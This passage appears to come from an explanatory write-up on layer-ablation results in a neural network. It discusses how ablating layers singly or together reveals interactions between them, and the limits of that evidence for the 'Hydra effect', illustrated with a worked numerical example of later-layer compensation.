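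Removing only the second pass of layer 13 worsened performance by 4.28, more than three times as much as removing the second passes of layers 13, 14 and 15 together. Ablating a single layer can therefore overstate its importance as well as understate it when neighbouring layers depend on one another.

The adjacent and spaced groups contain different layers, so the distance between layers may not explain their different results. Some adjacent pairs interact much less than others. Ablating layers 10 and 11 together had 47% of the summed effect of ablating each alone, while the figure for layers 9 and 10 was 97%.

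These results are only indirect evidence about the Hydra effect. Zhang and colleagues measured the loss at the output, and note that identifying compensation would require measuring how later layers respond to the removal. They also removed only a layer's second pass, so the first pass could still supply much of the same information.

A later layer may be compensating even when ablating two layers together lowers the logit by about the sum of their separate effects. Suppose two layers each add 2.0 to the logit, and a later layer restores 70% of whatever is removed. Ablating either layer alone lowers the logit by 0.6, and ablating both lowers it by 1.2, which is exactly the sum.
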